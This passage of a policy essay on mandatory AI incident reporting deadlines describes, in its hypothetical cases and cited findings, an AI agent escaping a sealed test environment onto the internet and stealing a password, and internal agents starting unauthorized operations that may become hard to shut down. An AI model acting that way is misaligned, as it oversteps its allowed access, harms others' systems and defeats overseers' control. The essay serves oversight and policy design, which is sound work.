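- An agent gets onto the internet from a sealed test environment, and staff shut it down before it enters anyone else's systems. They confirm this at 9 a.m. on a Tuesday and have until 9 a.m. on Wednesday to report it. If they later find that the agent had stolen a password and is still using it elsewhere, the four-hour limit applies from that discovery.
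- On March 1, a model in training reaches the set score on a test of biological skills. The company suspects an error but must report the score by March 4. NIST prepares its own test. On March 20, the company finds that the answers had been in the training data, and it retracts the report.

The third example shows why a retraction should carry no penalty. The company was right to report the score before it had resolved its doubts. The 72-hour limit assumes that the model stays under tight control during that time. If the company wanted to give the model to thousands of internal agents on March 2, it should have to report first.

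*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes recording the actions of agents and people in a log that is hard to alter unnoticed. The log could help settle disputes about when a reporting period began, because it would show when a company detected an incident and what evidence it had at each stage.

Neither agency has these duties now. Because of CIRCIA's 72-hour minimum, Congress would probably have to set the two shorter limits itself.

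### The case for one deadline

With several deadlines, tired staff would have to classify an incident before they knew how long they had to report it. For example, they would have to decide whether an AI agent was still active in someone else's systems. Companies could also be tempted to choose the category with the longest deadline, and the agency might not find out until the follow-up report.

A single 24-hour deadline for every listed event would avoid most of this. NIST would receive some test scores two days sooner than necessary, which would do little harm. The main weakness is that 24 hours is too long when an agent is still attacking a hospital. A law could deal with that by also requiring companies to call immediately while a danger continues, without setting a second deadline in hours.

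This simpler version is probably the better place to start, because most of the numbers needed to justify several deadlines are unknown. No agency has shown how quickly it can act on an AI incident, and nobody knows how many false alarms a given list would produce. The time it takes to detect an incident is known only for incidents that were eventually discovered, so the worst cases may be missing.

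W is the hardest to estimate, and it may be shrinking. METR judged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start small unauthorized operations but could not make them hard to shut down. It expected such operations to become much more robust within months, which would leave outsiders less time to help.

Each report should state when the event began, when the company discovered it and when the company finished its assessment, and the agency should record when it acted. After a few dozen reports, lawmakers would have data they now lack on how long discovery, assessment and agency action take, and could see which events need their own deadline.
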